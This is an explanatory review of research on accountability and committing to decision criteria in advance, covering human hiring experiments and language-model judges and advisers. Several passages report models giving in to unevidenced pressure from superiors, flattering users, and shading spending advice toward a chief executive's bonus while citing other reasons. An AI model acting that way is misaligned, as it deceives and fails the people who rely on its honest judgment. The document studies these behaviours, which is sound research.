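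The model then received a message from the engagement partner (the associate's superior), a fellow associate or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). The sender called the estimate too high or too low and asked the model to reconsider, but offered no evidence. Some messages from the partner also hinted at a promotion for the associate, and some from the CFO hinted at a job with the client. For comparison, other messages included an irrelevant remark about a meeting or an office move, and a control message only asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate.

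When the client's finance chief wanted a lower estimate, which would have made the company's profits look better, the models lowered it in 2 of 371 trials. The six GPT-6 and Claude models also rarely lowered it when colleagues wanted them to (10 of 538 trials). But they raised it in 25% of trials when the partner wanted it higher and in 19% when the fellow associate did, compared with 4% after the control message. Two smaller open models complied much more often. When the partner wanted a lower estimate, Gemma 4 31B gave one in all 38 trials and Qwen3.8 27B did in 43 of 48.

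The models gave in less often when a message hinted at a career benefit (52 of 1,484 messages) than when it contained the irrelevant remark (194 of 1,484). When the client hinted at a job, the models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials. Their responses differed when the partner hinted at a promotion, a situation the profession's ethics code leaves more to the accountant's judgment. The GPT-6 models referred the matter in 72% of those trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

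Earlier studies found that human auditors often gave in to superiors and clients, and that career incentives mostly pulled them towards the client. Those findings are hard to compare with Wang's, because Wang tested no people and the superiors in the earlier studies gave blunter instructions. It is also hard to tell whether the models defended a position because they had committed to it, as people do. Their first estimates were correct, so a careful auditor would have held firm too. Wang left out the 61 trials in which the first estimate was not the supported one. Those trials would be a better test, because a model that defended those estimates just as firmly would be bolstering.

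The experiment cannot show how requiring a justification affects a model's answers, because every condition required a rationale of one or two sentences and none asked for fuller documentation.

### Telling a model whom it answers to

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of accountability. Eight models, mostly from older generations than Wang's, advised a fictional company on whether to cut spending. The prompt described each model as "accountable to" the chief executive, the board or an outside audit firm. Every prompt also included a $250,000 bonus for the chief executive if operating income reached $9.8 million. The company was on course to reach that target in half the trials and $30,000 short in the other half, where cutting research or marketing would secure the bonus.

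Falling short of the target increased the recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points of the budget when the model reported to the chief executive, 3.5 when it reported to the board and 4.3 when it reported to the auditor. The 3.8-point gap between chief executive and auditor is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.065 one-sided, 0.129 two-sided). A follow-up with four of the models is more convincing. The model always reported to the chief executive, and falling short of the target increased the cuts by 12.2 points when the chief executive received the bonus and 4.2 points when another executive did.

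The chief executive never expressed a view, so the models would have had to infer one from the bonus. Their explanations to the chief executive sometimes mentioned the bonus and sometimes didn't. In one trial, the model calculated in its reasoning that ending a research programme would secure the bonus, and added that the bonus should not be the main consideration. It recommended ending the programme, citing the departure of the lead chemist and pressure on profit margins. These are reasonable criteria, and they may have been the real ones, since a short explanation has to leave something out.

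So and Imas also tested a prompt that had the model imagine auditors overseeing its recommendation, but this did not measurably reduce the effect of the bonus. Stating that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation cut the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9. Similarly, expecting an interview did not help the students who predicted Robert's grades identify which facts to ignore.

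*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) examined bias against speakers of African American English. It came close to asking models to justify their judgments, but it did not tell them to expect an audience. One prompt asked the model whether a judgment was justified by what the speaker said or rested on how they said it. Another told the model to act as an unbiased analyst. This cut the gap between dialects by 67% in one model but widened it in Llama 3.2, so the effect of such instructions evidently depends on the model.

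None of these experiments tests Tetlock's conditions, and no published study seems to have done so. A neutral prompt doesn't tell the model that anyone will question its answer, so it isn't equivalent to an audience with unknown views. In a direct test, researchers would tell a model that it must justify its answer to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics it doesn't know, and compare the results with those from a prompt that doesn't mention justification. They would also vary whether the model learns about the audience before or after answering. They could then score the reasoning for complexity, as Tetlock and colleagues did. So far, there is evidence that models conform to an audience's known views, but none that an audience with unknown views makes them more self-critical.

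### Similar behaviour, different causes

Models that seem to conform to other people may be responding mostly to the repeated answer itself. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models a question, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. The models abandoned 79.4% of their correct answers when the lines were attributed to a panel of expert professors, 66.5% when the lines named no speaker, and 57.4% when they were attributed to unnamed people. When only asked to double-check, the models abandoned 10.3%.

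Most of the effect remains when there is no speaker, so a wish to please the speaker cannot explain most of it. Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat repeated text as evidence. Psychologists similarly distinguish people who follow a group because they think it knows better from people who follow it to be accepted. Tetlock's theory is mainly about the wish for acceptance. The same models were swayed as much by a "retrieved reference" as by the experts, which makes it less likely that they were taking any text in the prompt to be the user's opinion.

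Uncertainty matters in larger models too. Yang and colleagues tested eight recent models, with reasoning switched off, in conversations where users pushed an answer for three turns. By the end, the models had accepted 1.3% of false claims about well-established facts but 29.7% of wrong answers to logic puzzles that took many clues to check. On those puzzles, they gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could. Two of the models, retested with maximum reasoning, never gave in on the puzzles. Going along with a confident user may be a reasonable guess for a model that can't find the answer.

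That explanation works less well when there is no fact to check. The models endorsed the user's preferred option in 77.0% of conversations about personal choices, but took the user's side in only 13.1% of those about contested policies, where training encourages neutrality. A user may well be the best judge of a personal choice. How much a police chief's education should count is not a personal choice in that sense, but it can't be looked up either. Neither result shows how far a model would adjust the weights for a user who had already named a favourite.

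Researchers can check whether people show "elastic-band shifts", returning to their original opinions once the audience has gone. The same check reveals little about a language model, because a new conversation without the user's opinion normally contains no trace of the old one. The model may therefore return to its original answer whether it had treated that opinion as evidence or had only been agreeable.

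## Fixing criteria before seeing the case: experiments on people

Someone who expects to justify a decision can still look at the candidates before deciding what should count. Committing to criteria beforehand prevents this. The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested its effect in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the source of the choice between a police chief with street experience and one with education.

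### Michael, Michelle and the job of police chief

In Uhlmann and Cohen's first experiment, people assessed applicants for police chief whose strength was either street experience or education. The researchers varied whether the educated applicant was a man or a woman and kept the qualifications the same. People also rated how much each qualification mattered for the job. On average, they rated the importance of education at 8.27 when the man had it and 7.07 when the woman had it.

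A stereotype could help the man by making him look tougher or cleverer than a woman with the same file, which would raise his scores. It could also change what people think the job requires, so that they give more weight to whatever he is good at. Uhlmann and Cohen found a change only in the weights, so an auditor who checked every score against the file would have found nothing wrong.

A shift of 1.2 points changes the winner only in close contests. Suppose people rate street experience at 7.5 in both cases, and each criterion's weight is its rating divided by the total. Education then has a weight of 0.52 when the man has it and 0.49 when the woman does. Finalist B, who has the better degrees, would beat finalist A either way, since B wins whenever education's weight is above 4/9 (about 0.44). But if one finalist scored 8 on street experience and 6 on education, and the other scored the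 reverse, the more educated finalist would win at 0.52 and lose at 0.49.

The shift did not always favour men. When the job was professor of women's studies, people adjusted the criteria to suit the female applicant.

In the police chief experiment, the people who considered themselves most objective showed the most bias. The correlation alone doesn't show why. Feeling objective may have made them less careful about their own preferences, or they may have felt objective because they had found a respectable criterion that favoured the man.

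### Committing before learning the applicant's gender

Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment had 117 participants. Some committed to hiring criteria before learning whether the applicant was a man or a woman, and others did not. The table shows how favourably the male participants then rated the applicant.

| | Male applicant | Female applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pre-commitment | 6.06 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
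| With pre-commitment | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |

The male applicant's advantage disappeared. His ratings fell by 0.99 points, and the female applicant's rose by 0.78. If those figures are right, the male raters had been overrating the man as well as underrating the woman.

If the criteria had been rationalizations in the narrow sense, added after the men had reached their verdict directly from the applicant's gender, fixing them early should not have changed the verdict. It did, so the criteria probably helped to produce the verdict. This fits the last of Siegel's possibilities, in which the stereotype changes the weights and the weights then change the decision.

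Another possible explanation is that the men guessed the study was about sexism, because they had written down what a police chief needs just before evaluating a female applicant. They might have rated her more generously for that reason, even if the criteria themselves did not constrain their judgment.

The experiment is also small for such a strong conclusion. It split 117 people across four versions (two kinds of applicant and two procedures), or about 29 per version, and only some of them were men. Even with 30 men per version, a comparison between two averages has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if the difference is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Testing whether pre-commitment reduced the bias is harder because it means comparing two differences, which makes the margin of error about 1.4 times (√2) as large. A study of this size can easily miss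 a moderate effect, and when it does detect one, the estimate tends to be too large.

### Reasons that follow the preferred candidate

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) found the same flexibility in six studies of hiring and college admissions, reported in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*. Casuistry here means clever but unsound reasoning about a particular case. They argue that people drawn to a candidate because of gender or race exaggerate the value of that candidate's qualifications, and so look unbiased to others and themselves.

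In *Divided Minds, Divided Morals*, Payne and Cameron describe a study by Norton and colleagues in which people chose a foreman for a construction company. Two candidates stood out, one stronger in education and the other in experience. The researchers randomly assigned a man's name to one résumé and a woman's name to the other. Most people chose the man. They usually cited education as the reason, but cited experience when the woman was better educated.

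No single answer in that study proves bias. Someone who picks the experienced man and cites experience may sincerely believe experience matters most on a building site. Researchers can detect the bias only by comparing groups, because groups that see the same résumés with the names switched should value education equally. An employer reviewing one decision has no such comparison group, so a well-argued report from a hiring panel is weak evidence that the panel was fair.

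Some decisions in the series favoured the participants' own group and others favoured another group, so flexible criteria can serve many preferences, including a wish to help a group that has suffered discrimination. According to Payne and Cameron, later studies in the series found that people who had decided this way remembered the criteria less well. This is a practical reason to write criteria down early, since a panel member who explains the decision a month later may be honestly reconstructing criteria they no longer remember.

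A follow-up suggests that asking judges for reasons before the verdict is too late if they have already read the files, because a preference may already have shaped their criteria. In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006) found that people's level of prejudice predicted both which candidate they chose and how they justified the choice. A second study showed that these justifications arose naturally while people were evaluating the candidates, and were not just devised afterwards for an audience.

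### The bias that did not reappear

Uhlmann later helped run a much larger study of the same question. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues combined materials from the first of the 2005 experiments with materials from a 2007 experiment on feeling objective. They registered their predictions in advance and tested four competing explanations. To help separate these, they threatened some participants' self-image and bolstered that of others, which should affect bias that comes from a motive but not a simple mistake in perception.

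| Explanation | Whom it predicts people will favour | What it predicts will change | Predicted effect of a threat to self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want to hire men for men's jobs | The man | The criteria | More bias towards men |
| Stereotypes distort how people see candidates | The man | Impressions of the candidate | None |
| People want to support women | The woman | The criteria | More bias towards women |
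| Participants recognise the study and avoid looking sexist | The woman | The criteria and impressions | None |

Tierney and colleagues report the results as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with positive values meaning a preference for the male candidate. Male evaluators slightly favoured the woman (d = −0.128), and female evaluators had almost no preference (d = 0.018). If the male evaluators' ratings follow a bell curve, the female candidate's average rating is higher than about 55% of the male candidate's ratings, where 50% would mean no difference.

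Overall, the candidate's gender affected neither the criteria nor people's impressions. None of the four explanations fits all the results. People who rejected sexist beliefs or had taken part in a similar study tended to favour the woman, which supports the last two. Threatening men's self-image made them rate the woman less favourably, as the first explanation predicts, but they still did not prefer the man. Tierney and colleagues think the best explanation is that participants recognised the study, partly because male participants favoured the woman more than female participants did. They note that men more often say they fear appearing sexist, while women are more supportive of feminism.

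Researchers in the field had not expected this. Of the 194 who forecast the results, 184 predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women, and the average predicted effect size for male evaluators was d = 0.357.

The original bias may have been a chance result from small samples, which would explain why it did not reappear. Attitudes may also have changed in the fifteen years between the studies, a period that included the #MeToo movement. Or participants may have learned to recognise this kind of experiment, in which case their ratings are weak evidence of how they would treat a real applicant. The 2020 result is not isolated, since the business students who sorted job applications for Self and colleagues also rated women slightly higher than equally qualified men.

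Tierney and colleagues did not rerun the third experiment from 2005, so their replication does not test the pre-commitment result. It does make that result less secure, because the experiment relied on a preference for men that did not appear in the replication, which was larger and used similar materials. Pre-commitment can't remove a preference that people don't have. But if Uhlmann and Cohen were right about how it works, it should also remove the slight preference for women, at least to the extent that this preference works through the criteria. A new experiment could test that prediction without needing participants who discriminate against women.

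### Committing to a research method before seeing its results

Better evidence for pre-commitment comes from experiments on how people respond to new information. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) first gave participants difficult anagrams. Some participants predicted their performance before starting, while others reported what they would have predicted only after finishing.

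People's predictions were further from their actual performance when they made them beforehand than when they reported them afterwards. Those who predicted beforehand also changed their opinion of their own verbal ability more. For example, someone who solves four anagrams out of ten can say afterwards that they expected about five, and conclude that they know themselves well. If they had written down eight beforehand, they would have to explain the gap. In later studies, Ebersole found no sign that people misremembered their earlier opinion of their ability. Pre-commitment seems to have worked by widening the gap between prediction and result.

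In a sixth study, Ebersole applied the idea to the standards people use to judge evidence. Participants had opinions about whether young children do better at home or in day care. They learned about two studies of the question. One assigned children to groups at random, and the other used statistical matching to make existing groups comparable. Some participants had to say which method was more valid before learning what either study found.

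Participants who had not committed themselves rejected the method and findings of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. Among those who had, prior beliefs no longer predicted how they evaluated the evidence, and they changed their beliefs more in response to it. This experiment closely parallels the hiring experiment, with research methods in place of qualifications and a study's result in place of the applicant's gender. It is stronger evidence than the 2005 experiment because it had a large sample and a hypothesis registered in advance.

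But Ebersole's result concerns what people believe, whereas theories of constructed criteria usually concern what people want. Beliefs and wants normally align, because parents who think day care is harmful tend not to use it. In 2011, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross had tried to separate the two by studying people who believed that home care was better but planned to use day care. Such people should expect the evidence to favour home care while hoping that it favours day care. They preferred whichever method made day care look harmless, which matched their hopes rather than their expectations.

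When Tierney and colleagues reanalysed Ebersole's data, they found the reverse: the conflicted participants judged the methods by their beliefs, and their wishes made no difference. Parents who had already chosen a form of care were no more biased than people who only expected to have children, although parents have more to justify. Since wishes had no effect in this sample, the study could not show whether pre-commitment would have restrained them. The result may not apply to a hiring panel that wants a particular candidate, because the panel has a wish as well as a belief.

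There is also a question of whether the bias that Ebersole removed was entirely irrational, as Tierney and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Anna has good reason to be 90% sure that home care is better. She thinks that a study has a 70% chance of being sound, in which case it finds the truth, and a 30% chance of being flawed, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. If the study favours home care, the probability that it is sound rises to 81%:

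(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.63 / 0.78 ≈ 0.81

If the study favours day care, the probability falls to 32%:

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.07 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32

Anna is right to trust the surprising study less, provided her original confidence was justified. If she had promised to trust both studies equally, she would have ignored information.

An applicant's sex has no bearing on whether police chiefs need degrees, so the same reasoning does not excuse the people who raised the importance of education for Michael. Other facts in a file can be legitimate reasons to change the criteria. A panel might read an application from someone who has run a mental health team and realise it had forgotten to consider how officers deal with people in crisis. Strict pre-commitment would stop the panel from using that insight, so it works best when people can say in advance which facts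 must not influence the criteria and hide only those.

### Feeling objective

Stating criteria can have the side effect of increasing bias if it makes people feel that they are objective. In *I Think It, Therefore It's True* (2007), Uhlmann and Cohen led some participants to see themselves as objective before they evaluated job applicants. These participants relied more on their sexist beliefs and on stereotypes that the researchers had brought to mind. The explanation in the title is that people who trust their own objectivity treat whatever comes to mind as a sound judgment.

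The psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues found that people were readier to admit to bias in general than in any specific instance. People also tended to see their own personal connection to an issue as a source of insight, but a similar connection as a source of bias in someone who disagreed with them. Ross and his colleagues suggest that people judge themselves by looking inward for signs of bias, and often find none, but judge others using general theories about what makes people biased. A panel member could therefore agree that everyone has prejudices, search their conscience about the two finalists, and sincerely report that none applied.

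The evidence that feeling objective increases discrimination against women is much less secure. In the 2020 study, men who were led to feel objective rated female candidates more favourably, the opposite of the 2007 result. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* re-examined another of the 2007 experiments, this time with male university students in Japan, and found no significant effects.

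Feeling objective might strengthen whatever preference people already have, which would explain why people who felt objective adjusted the criteria to suit men in 2005 and women in 2020. But nobody proposed this explanation before the results came in, and it doesn't account for the Japanese students unless they had no preference to strengthen. To test it, researchers would need to measure people's preferences beforehand and then predict which way each person's criteria will move.

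Research on age discrimination shows more clearly that stated criteria can mislead. *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* (Lindner, Graser and Nosek, 2014) found that people under a norm of treating applicants fairly said expertise mattered more and age mattered less. However, those who thought of themselves as objective still favoured the younger applicant just as they did without the norm. An employer who looked only at the stated criteria would have wrongly concluded that the norm had worked.

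Organizations can also encourage this confidence by advertising their fairness. Castilla and Benard (2010) asked whether management's efforts to reward merit help inequality persist. In three experiments, 445 people with managerial experience advised on employees' bonuses, promotions and dismissals. When the company's stated values emphasised merit, participants gave a man a larger bonus than an equally qualified woman.

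A company can commit to merit without committing to criteria. The statement "We reward merit" doesn't specify whether sales should count for more than teamwork, so it leaves managers free to choose the weights while giving them a reason to feel that the process is fair. Castilla and Benard's result is therefore a warning against announcing a principle without specifying how to apply it. It doesn't show that managers who had fixed the weights in advance would have awarded the same bonuses.

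### When giving reasons makes judgment worse

Putting their reasons into words can harm people's judgment even when they have no prejudice. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that expert tasters had ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The second group's ratings agreed fairly well with the experts', with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for the students who gave reasons.

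Wilson and Schooler think that people don't have full access to what makes them like a jam, so when asked for reasons, they mention whatever is easiest to put into words. A student might notice that one jam is lumpy, decide that lumps are bad, and lower the rating, even though lumps had hardly affected how much they enjoyed it. Because the reason then influences the verdict, this isn't rationalization in the narrow sense. It still fails the content test, because the criterion is a poor one and makes the verdict worse.

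Wilson and Schooler found a similar problem when students chose university courses. Students who analysed their reasons and students who evaluated every attribute of every course both made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. The second procedure resembles filling in a detailed scoring sheet. The researchers suggest that going through many attributes makes the options seem more alike, because nearly every option has good and bad points. The students who predicted Robert's grades for Tetlock and Boettger made a related mistake when they gave the one useful fact about him less weight because it came with useless ones.

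How far the jam experiment applies to hiring depends on what counts as a good answer. People may know which jam they like without being able to say why, and tasting gives them immediate feedback. A panel has no similar reason to trust its first impression of a police chief, and stereotypes are most likely to have an effect at that stage. The students gave their reasons after tasting the jams, so the experiment doesn't test pre-commitment. It does suggest that a panel writing its criteria in advance may choose those that are easiest to name, such as degrees and years of service, and then be bound by them.

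### Timing, hidden facts and explicit criteria

A judge who pre-commits states the criteria explicitly, early, and without knowing some fact about the case. Each of these could explain the effect of pre-commitment. The experiments help to separate these explanations because they differ in what people knew when they stated their criteria or reasons.

| Experiment | What people knew at that point | What happened |
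|---|---|---|
| Uhlmann and Cohen, first experiment | The applicants' qualifications and gender | Education mattered more when the man had it |
| Uhlmann and Cohen, pre-commitment group | Not the applicant's gender | Men no longer favoured the male applicant |
| Ebersole, child care study | The two research methods, but not the results | Prior beliefs no longer predicted how people judged the evidence |
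| Wilson and Schooler, jam study | How the jams tasted | Ratings moved away from the experts' |
| Simonson, main study | The attributes, but not the products | Decoys still affected people's choices |

Stating criteria explicitly isn't enough by itself. The people who gave education an importance of 8.27 or 7.07 did so, and the bias appeared in those numbers. Stating criteria early isn't enough either, if early only means before the verdict. The jam students gave their reasons before their ratings, and Norton and colleagues found in 2006 that people were already forming justifications while they evaluated the candidates.

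In both successful experiments, people did not know the biasing fact when they set their criteria. They cannot adjust the weight they give education to fit an applicant's gender if they don't know the gender yet. Timing matters mainly because it determines what the judge knows. A panel that wrote its criteria a month before the interviews would gain little if everyone already knew that the deputy chief was applying and that her strength was education.

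Hiding the fact doesn't fully explain the results, because people learned it before they gave their verdict. The men in the 2005 pre-commitment group knew whether they were rating a man or a woman and could have changed their minds about what mattered. They probably kept to their earlier criteria because they had stated them explicitly. On this explanation, hiding the gender kept it from affecting the weights, and stating the criteria made the weights harder to abandon. Neither experiment proves this, since neither compared people who stated their criteria with people who only thought about them.

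Decoys still swayed Simonson's students after they had rated the attributes. Committing to criteria in advance keeps people from shifting the weights to suit a case, but other biases can remain. In the hiring experiments, the files described the applicants clearly, so participants had little room to adjust the scores. They would have much more room in an interview.

A better experiment would separate the parts of pre-commitment. One group would state criteria without knowing the applicant's gender and learn it before the verdict, as in 2005. Another would know the gender from the start but state criteria before the verdict. A third would spend the same time thinking about the job without stating any criteria, and a fourth would never learn the gender. If the fourth group were as fair as the first, an employer who can remove names from applications wouldn't need pre-commitment to prevent this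 bias. Pre-commitment would still be useful when a panel interviews candidates, because an interview soon reveals a candidate's gender and age.

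## Criteria-first prompting of language models

Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to say what a police chief needs before telling them an applicant's gender. Developers can similarly leave the case out of a language model's prompt until the model has written its criteria, but many criteria-first systems include the case from the start.

### What the model sees at each step

The criteria may come from people, another model or the judge itself, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). For pre-commitment, what the writer of the criteria had seen before writing them matters more than who the writer is.

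| Procedure | What the writer of the criteria sees | What the judge sees when it decides | Is it pre-commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People supply a rubric | The task or the question | The question, the answers, the rubric | Yes, unless they had seen the answers |
| The model writes criteria with the answers in view | The question, the answers | The question, the answers, its criteria | No |
| The model writes criteria from the question alone | The question | The question, the answers, its criteria | Yes |
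| A separate call writes criteria, which software then locks | Whatever the developer puts in that call | The text to judge, the locked criteria | Only if the call left out the answers |

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two pre-commitment procedures to produce rubrics. In the first, two annotators who saw only the instruction each wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements, and a senior reviewer kept those on which they agreed. Some requirements were implicit. For example, a good walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request doesn't mention them. In the second procedure, language models wrote rubrics from the instruction alone.

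*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system that keeps the scoring criteria fixed. A language model converts a rubric written by people into a checklist, descriptions of each score and rules about evidence. Software stores the result with a hash, a code that changes if anyone edits the file, and reuses the same file for every text. The judge marks each checklist item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence, which the software checks against the text where it can. This is also pre-commitment, because the call that produces the checklist contains no texts to score.

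Locking and pre-commitment are separate safeguards. If a developer locked criteria that a model wrote after seeing both answers, this would preserve any bias that had shaped them. A judge can also commit to criteria in advance and then apply them badly. One judge that Zhang and colleagues studied noted that both answers failed a mandatory requirement, then chose the answer that met more of the listed items.

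*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubrics by whether their criteria come from the task, from models' outputs or from outside knowledge such as legal standards. Criteria based on outputs can still be committed to in advance if they come from answers other than the one being judged, such as a model's past mistakes.

The same question arises when a model makes a decision instead of grading text. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents, each representing a stakeholder, propose both options and criteria. The system merges their lists, then the agents weight the criteria and score the options. This leaves a clear record of the decision, but the agents already know the options when they set the weights, so they could choose weights that favor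 a particular option.

Developers can also limit how much the score on one criterion affects another by judging each criterion in a separate call, as *Autorubric* (2026) does. A high score for clarity, for example, isn't in the input when the model scores accuracy. But each call still includes the whole answer, so its polish can influence every score.

### Fixed criteria and evidence before preference

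Tapwal and colleagues tested whether a judge model resists misleading labels better when it has fixed criteria, or when it must record evidence before stating a preference. They call an explanation faithful if it reflects the features of the texts that determined the ranking, and use "rationalization bias" for a systematic tendency to give plausible explanations that don't. With X as the texts' relevant features, r as the ranking and e as the explanation, they express faithfulness as

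Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X)

This formula doesn't capture the definition well. The judges ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, so a given prompt should always produce the same ranking. The explanation then adds no information about the ranking, so even a completely fabricated one satisfies the equation. Tapwal and colleagues did not test it directly, because that would have required knowing every feature that affected the judge. They instead tested cue invariance, which is whether irrelevant labels changed the ranking or the explanation.

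Five small open models judged pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little to choose between them. Two people who checked a sample of 100 pairs declared ties in 94 and 92 cases. The judges saw each pair under five conditions:

- no labels;
- one summary labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of traditional software;
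- the same labels swapped;
- a credible-looking badge that carried no information;
- swapped labels, followed by a message revealing the original ones.

The plain prompt asked for the better summary and a brief explanation. The criteria prompt told the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The evidence-first procedure, which Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, had three steps. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting supporting passages, and was not allowed to give a verdict. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only those notes, which it could no longer edit. Finally, it combined the scores with equal weights.

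The table shows how often, out of about 1,000 pairs, each judge chose the summary labelled as a language model's work. The first number in each cell is how often the judge chose that same summary without labels.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Criteria prompt | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 → 1,000 | 97 → 680 | 34 → 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 → 860 | 110 → 660 | 37 → 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 → 1,000 | 206 → 920 | 93 → 90 |
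| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 → 750 | 168 → 867 | 58 → 68 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 → 1,000 | 142 → 805 | 50 → 51 |

Without labels, the criteria prompt was a clear improvement. Judges using it declared ties in 71% to 84% of cases, but they never did with the plain prompt, which also allowed ties. When labels were added, ties under the criteria prompt fell to between 8% and 22%. Under the evidence-first procedure, they stayed between 82% and 94% with or without labels.

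Labels changed more choices under the criteria prompt than under the plain prompt in all five models. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the criteria prompt, because the plain judges already chose the summary about half the time before it was labelled, which left fewer choices for the label to change. In four of the five models, the criteria judge still chose the labelled summary less often than the plain judge did.

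Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. These changes moved 4% to 11% of the plain judges' choices towards the altered summary, compared with 8% to 14% for the criteria judges and at most 2% for the evidence-first judges. The researchers suggest that confident writing earned undeserved credit under criteria such as fluency.

The wording of the published criteria prompt may partly explain its weakness. Tapwal and colleagues describe a procedure in which the judge writes notes and scores before the verdict, but their published prompt only names the four criteria and asks for a verdict followed by a short explanation. A judge that follows this format sees the criteria before giving its verdict but writes its reasoning afterwards, too late for the reasoning to affect the verdict.

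It is also unclear whether the labels' meaning caused the shift, although their presence plainly affected the judges. If the judges had simply preferred whatever carried the "language model" label, swapping the labels should have reversed their choices. Instead, Gemma with the criteria prompt chose the same summary 680 times under one labelling and 683 times under the other, and most of the other results are similar. Tapwal and colleagues describe the results for swapped labels in one place as movement against the label and in another as movement towards it.

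One of the paper's main measures divides movement towards the labelled summary by all movement, including movement towards the other summary or a tie. It captures the direction of the change but not its size, so a small change can produce a high score. With evidence first, Qwen chose the labelled summary 10 more times and the other summary 3 more times. This gives 10/13, or 0.77 out of a possible 1, although only about 1% of judgments changed.

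The prompts differed more clearly in how judges responded to a correction. When the researchers revealed the original labels after showing swapped ones, judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases with the plain prompt and 76% to 82% with the criteria prompt, but only 5% to 22% with the evidence-first prompt. Some of these changes may have been sycophantic, since correcting the labels could suggest that the verdict should change too.

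Explanations changed even when verdicts did not. In the tests with labels, the reported average difference between explanations written with and without them was about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those figures are hard to interpret because two unrelated texts would normally score no more than about 0.5 on the formula given. On a separate measure, the wording of the explanation fitted the label in about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's, but in at most 10% of the other models'.

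The judge could see the labels while it wrote its notes, so the evidence-first procedure is not pre-commitment. It may have worked because the judge had to quote passages, because it answered in several steps, or because the scoring was coarse. When each summary gets four scores from 0 to 5, two nearly identical summaries can easily earn the same total. Ties were usually the right answer here, so producing them counts in the procedure's favour. But the judge might also declare a tie when one summary is slightly better, or let a label influence its choice when it can no longer call a tie.

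### Judges that write their own criteria

Developers can train a judge to write criteria for each question instead of giving it a fixed list, since a list that works for poetry is little use for computer code. The three judges described next, all from 2025, learned mainly from whether their final verdict was right, so their training rewarded any criteria that accompanied correct verdicts.

To train EvalPlanner, Saha and colleagues had a model write five evaluation plans for each instruction and carry out each plan eight times, four for each order of the two answers. They then trained the model to prefer attempts that reached the right verdict over those that reached the wrong one, and repeated this with new examples generated by the improved model. Unlike the model that wrote the training plans, the finished judge is given both answers before it plans.

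DeepSeek-GRM, from Liu and colleagues, is also given the answers before it writes its principles. It then critiques the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. In the last stage of training, it received a reward of 1 if the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise.

Part of the judge's earlier training data came from telling a model which answer was best and having it write principles and a critique that led to that result. Liu and colleagues call this "hinted sampling" and found that the critiques sometimes took shortcuts, particularly on reasoning tasks. The data also included examples produced without hints, which seem to have been more useful. Before the final stage of training, leaving out the hinted examples lowered the judge's overall score from 68.8 to 68.0, and leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it to 67.4.

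In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prompt the judge to first classify the question as "chat" or "reasoning". For a reasoning question, the judge solves the problem itself before comparing the answers. For a chat question, it writes a rubric, assigns and justifies a weight for each criterion, and then compares the answers. Both answers are in the prompt from the start.

RM-R1 also learned to imitate about 8,700 explanations from stronger models, which were given a question, two answers and the correct choice, and asked to explain why that choice was right. A further stage of training then rewarded RM-R1 for correct verdicts. Reasons written to support a known answer can still be good, but this training gives a judge practice in writing criteria that fit a winner, and the reward doesn't penalise criteria that the judge would have changed if the other answer had won.

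One of RM-R1's published judgments concerns a question about the symptoms of sickle cell disease. The judge weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%, which seems sensible for a medical question. It then marks answer A down for listing "vision loss" as a symptom, although sickle cell disease can damage the eyes. Someone checking only the weights would miss this doubtful score, which helped decide the result.

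Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, avoid training the judge at all. They write a "meta-rubric", a set of instructions about which kinds of criteria to use, how to weight them and which faults are unacceptable. For each pair of answers, the judge lists the important differences, turns them into weighted criteria and compares the answers on each criterion. Its verdict vₖ on criterion k runs from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). Software outside the model then calculates the overall preference:

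s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

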